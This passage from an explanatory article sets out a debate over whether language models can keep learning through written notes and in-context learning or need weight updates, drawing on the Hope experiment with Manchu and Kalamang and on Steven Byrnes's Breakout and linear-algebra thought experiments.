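According to the post, however, text may not be enough. Context windows remain limited, finding the right passage among millions of tokens is hard, and each summary loses detail. A deeper concern is that in-context learning may only recombine concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

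Hope, an experimental design in which different parts of a model update at different rates as it reads, provides some evidence for this concern. Its developers had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model's ability in the first language collapsed once it began the second. Adding parts that update at three different rates restored nearly all of that ability. The comparison favours weight updates, but the modified models also had 15 billion tokens of further training, and they started from a Llama 3 model that is small by current standards. It is unclear whether a much larger frozen model would forget the first language in the same way.

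A commenter on the post thinks the main obstacle is data. Models train on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, receiving feedback and improving. With enough records of that process, current designs might learn to keep learning. This would help both approaches, because a model could learn to take better notes or to use weight updates better.

### Whether written notes can replace learning

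Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that no amount of imitation can teach a model to keep learning. He imagines training a transformer on the complete record of another program learning to play the video game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while processing its prompt. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice and argues that the transformer would at best learn to play Breakout, without learning to improve at a new game as the program did.

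Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people's notes and textbooks. He predicts that a model trained on data with no trace of linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its prompt, could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each can build only on the layers below, so it may run out of layers before it reaches the harder concepts. When it writes the next token, it starts again from the first layer with the same weights. A human student changes while reading, so a page that made no sense in the first week is easy by the fourth.

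One reply is that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing notes. After using all its layers to work out what a matrix is, the model can write an explanation, and every later token can start from that conclusion because it is now part of the input. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit the way it processes text, detect when one has not worked, and try another. The stored activations for these notes would then do much the same job as updated weights.

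Byrnes answers that a model's notes would only add to the textbooks already in its prompt. Those books explain what a matrix is, and if the model cannot understand them within one pass through its layers, it will not understand its own notes either. The critic responds that notes written for this particular model could be much easier for it to use than any existing textbook, and that automating AI research may not require learning a new field. The critic also accepts that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

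Other participants point out that the argument depends less on imitation than on the transformer's limited depth. A design that passed information from its last layer back to its first could avoid the problem even if it learned by imitation.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 supports the critic to some extent, because the model learned the rules of new games from its own experience and did well even when it could carry forward only its notes. But those games rely on basic ideas such as objects and counting, and each game's rules can probably fit in a short note. The games do not require the model to learn a long chain of new concepts, which is the kind of task Byrnes expects frozen models to fail.

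He also does not endorse test-time training in its present form. He does not count quickly creating LoRA adapters from documents as the kind of learning he means, and he doubts that models could acquire useful new concepts by training on their own output. Taking a few gradient steps on an ARC puzzle is very different from a student spending a month with a textbook. Researchers could also use the linear algebra experiment to test this by giving one copy of the model the textbooks in its prompt and training another copy on them.
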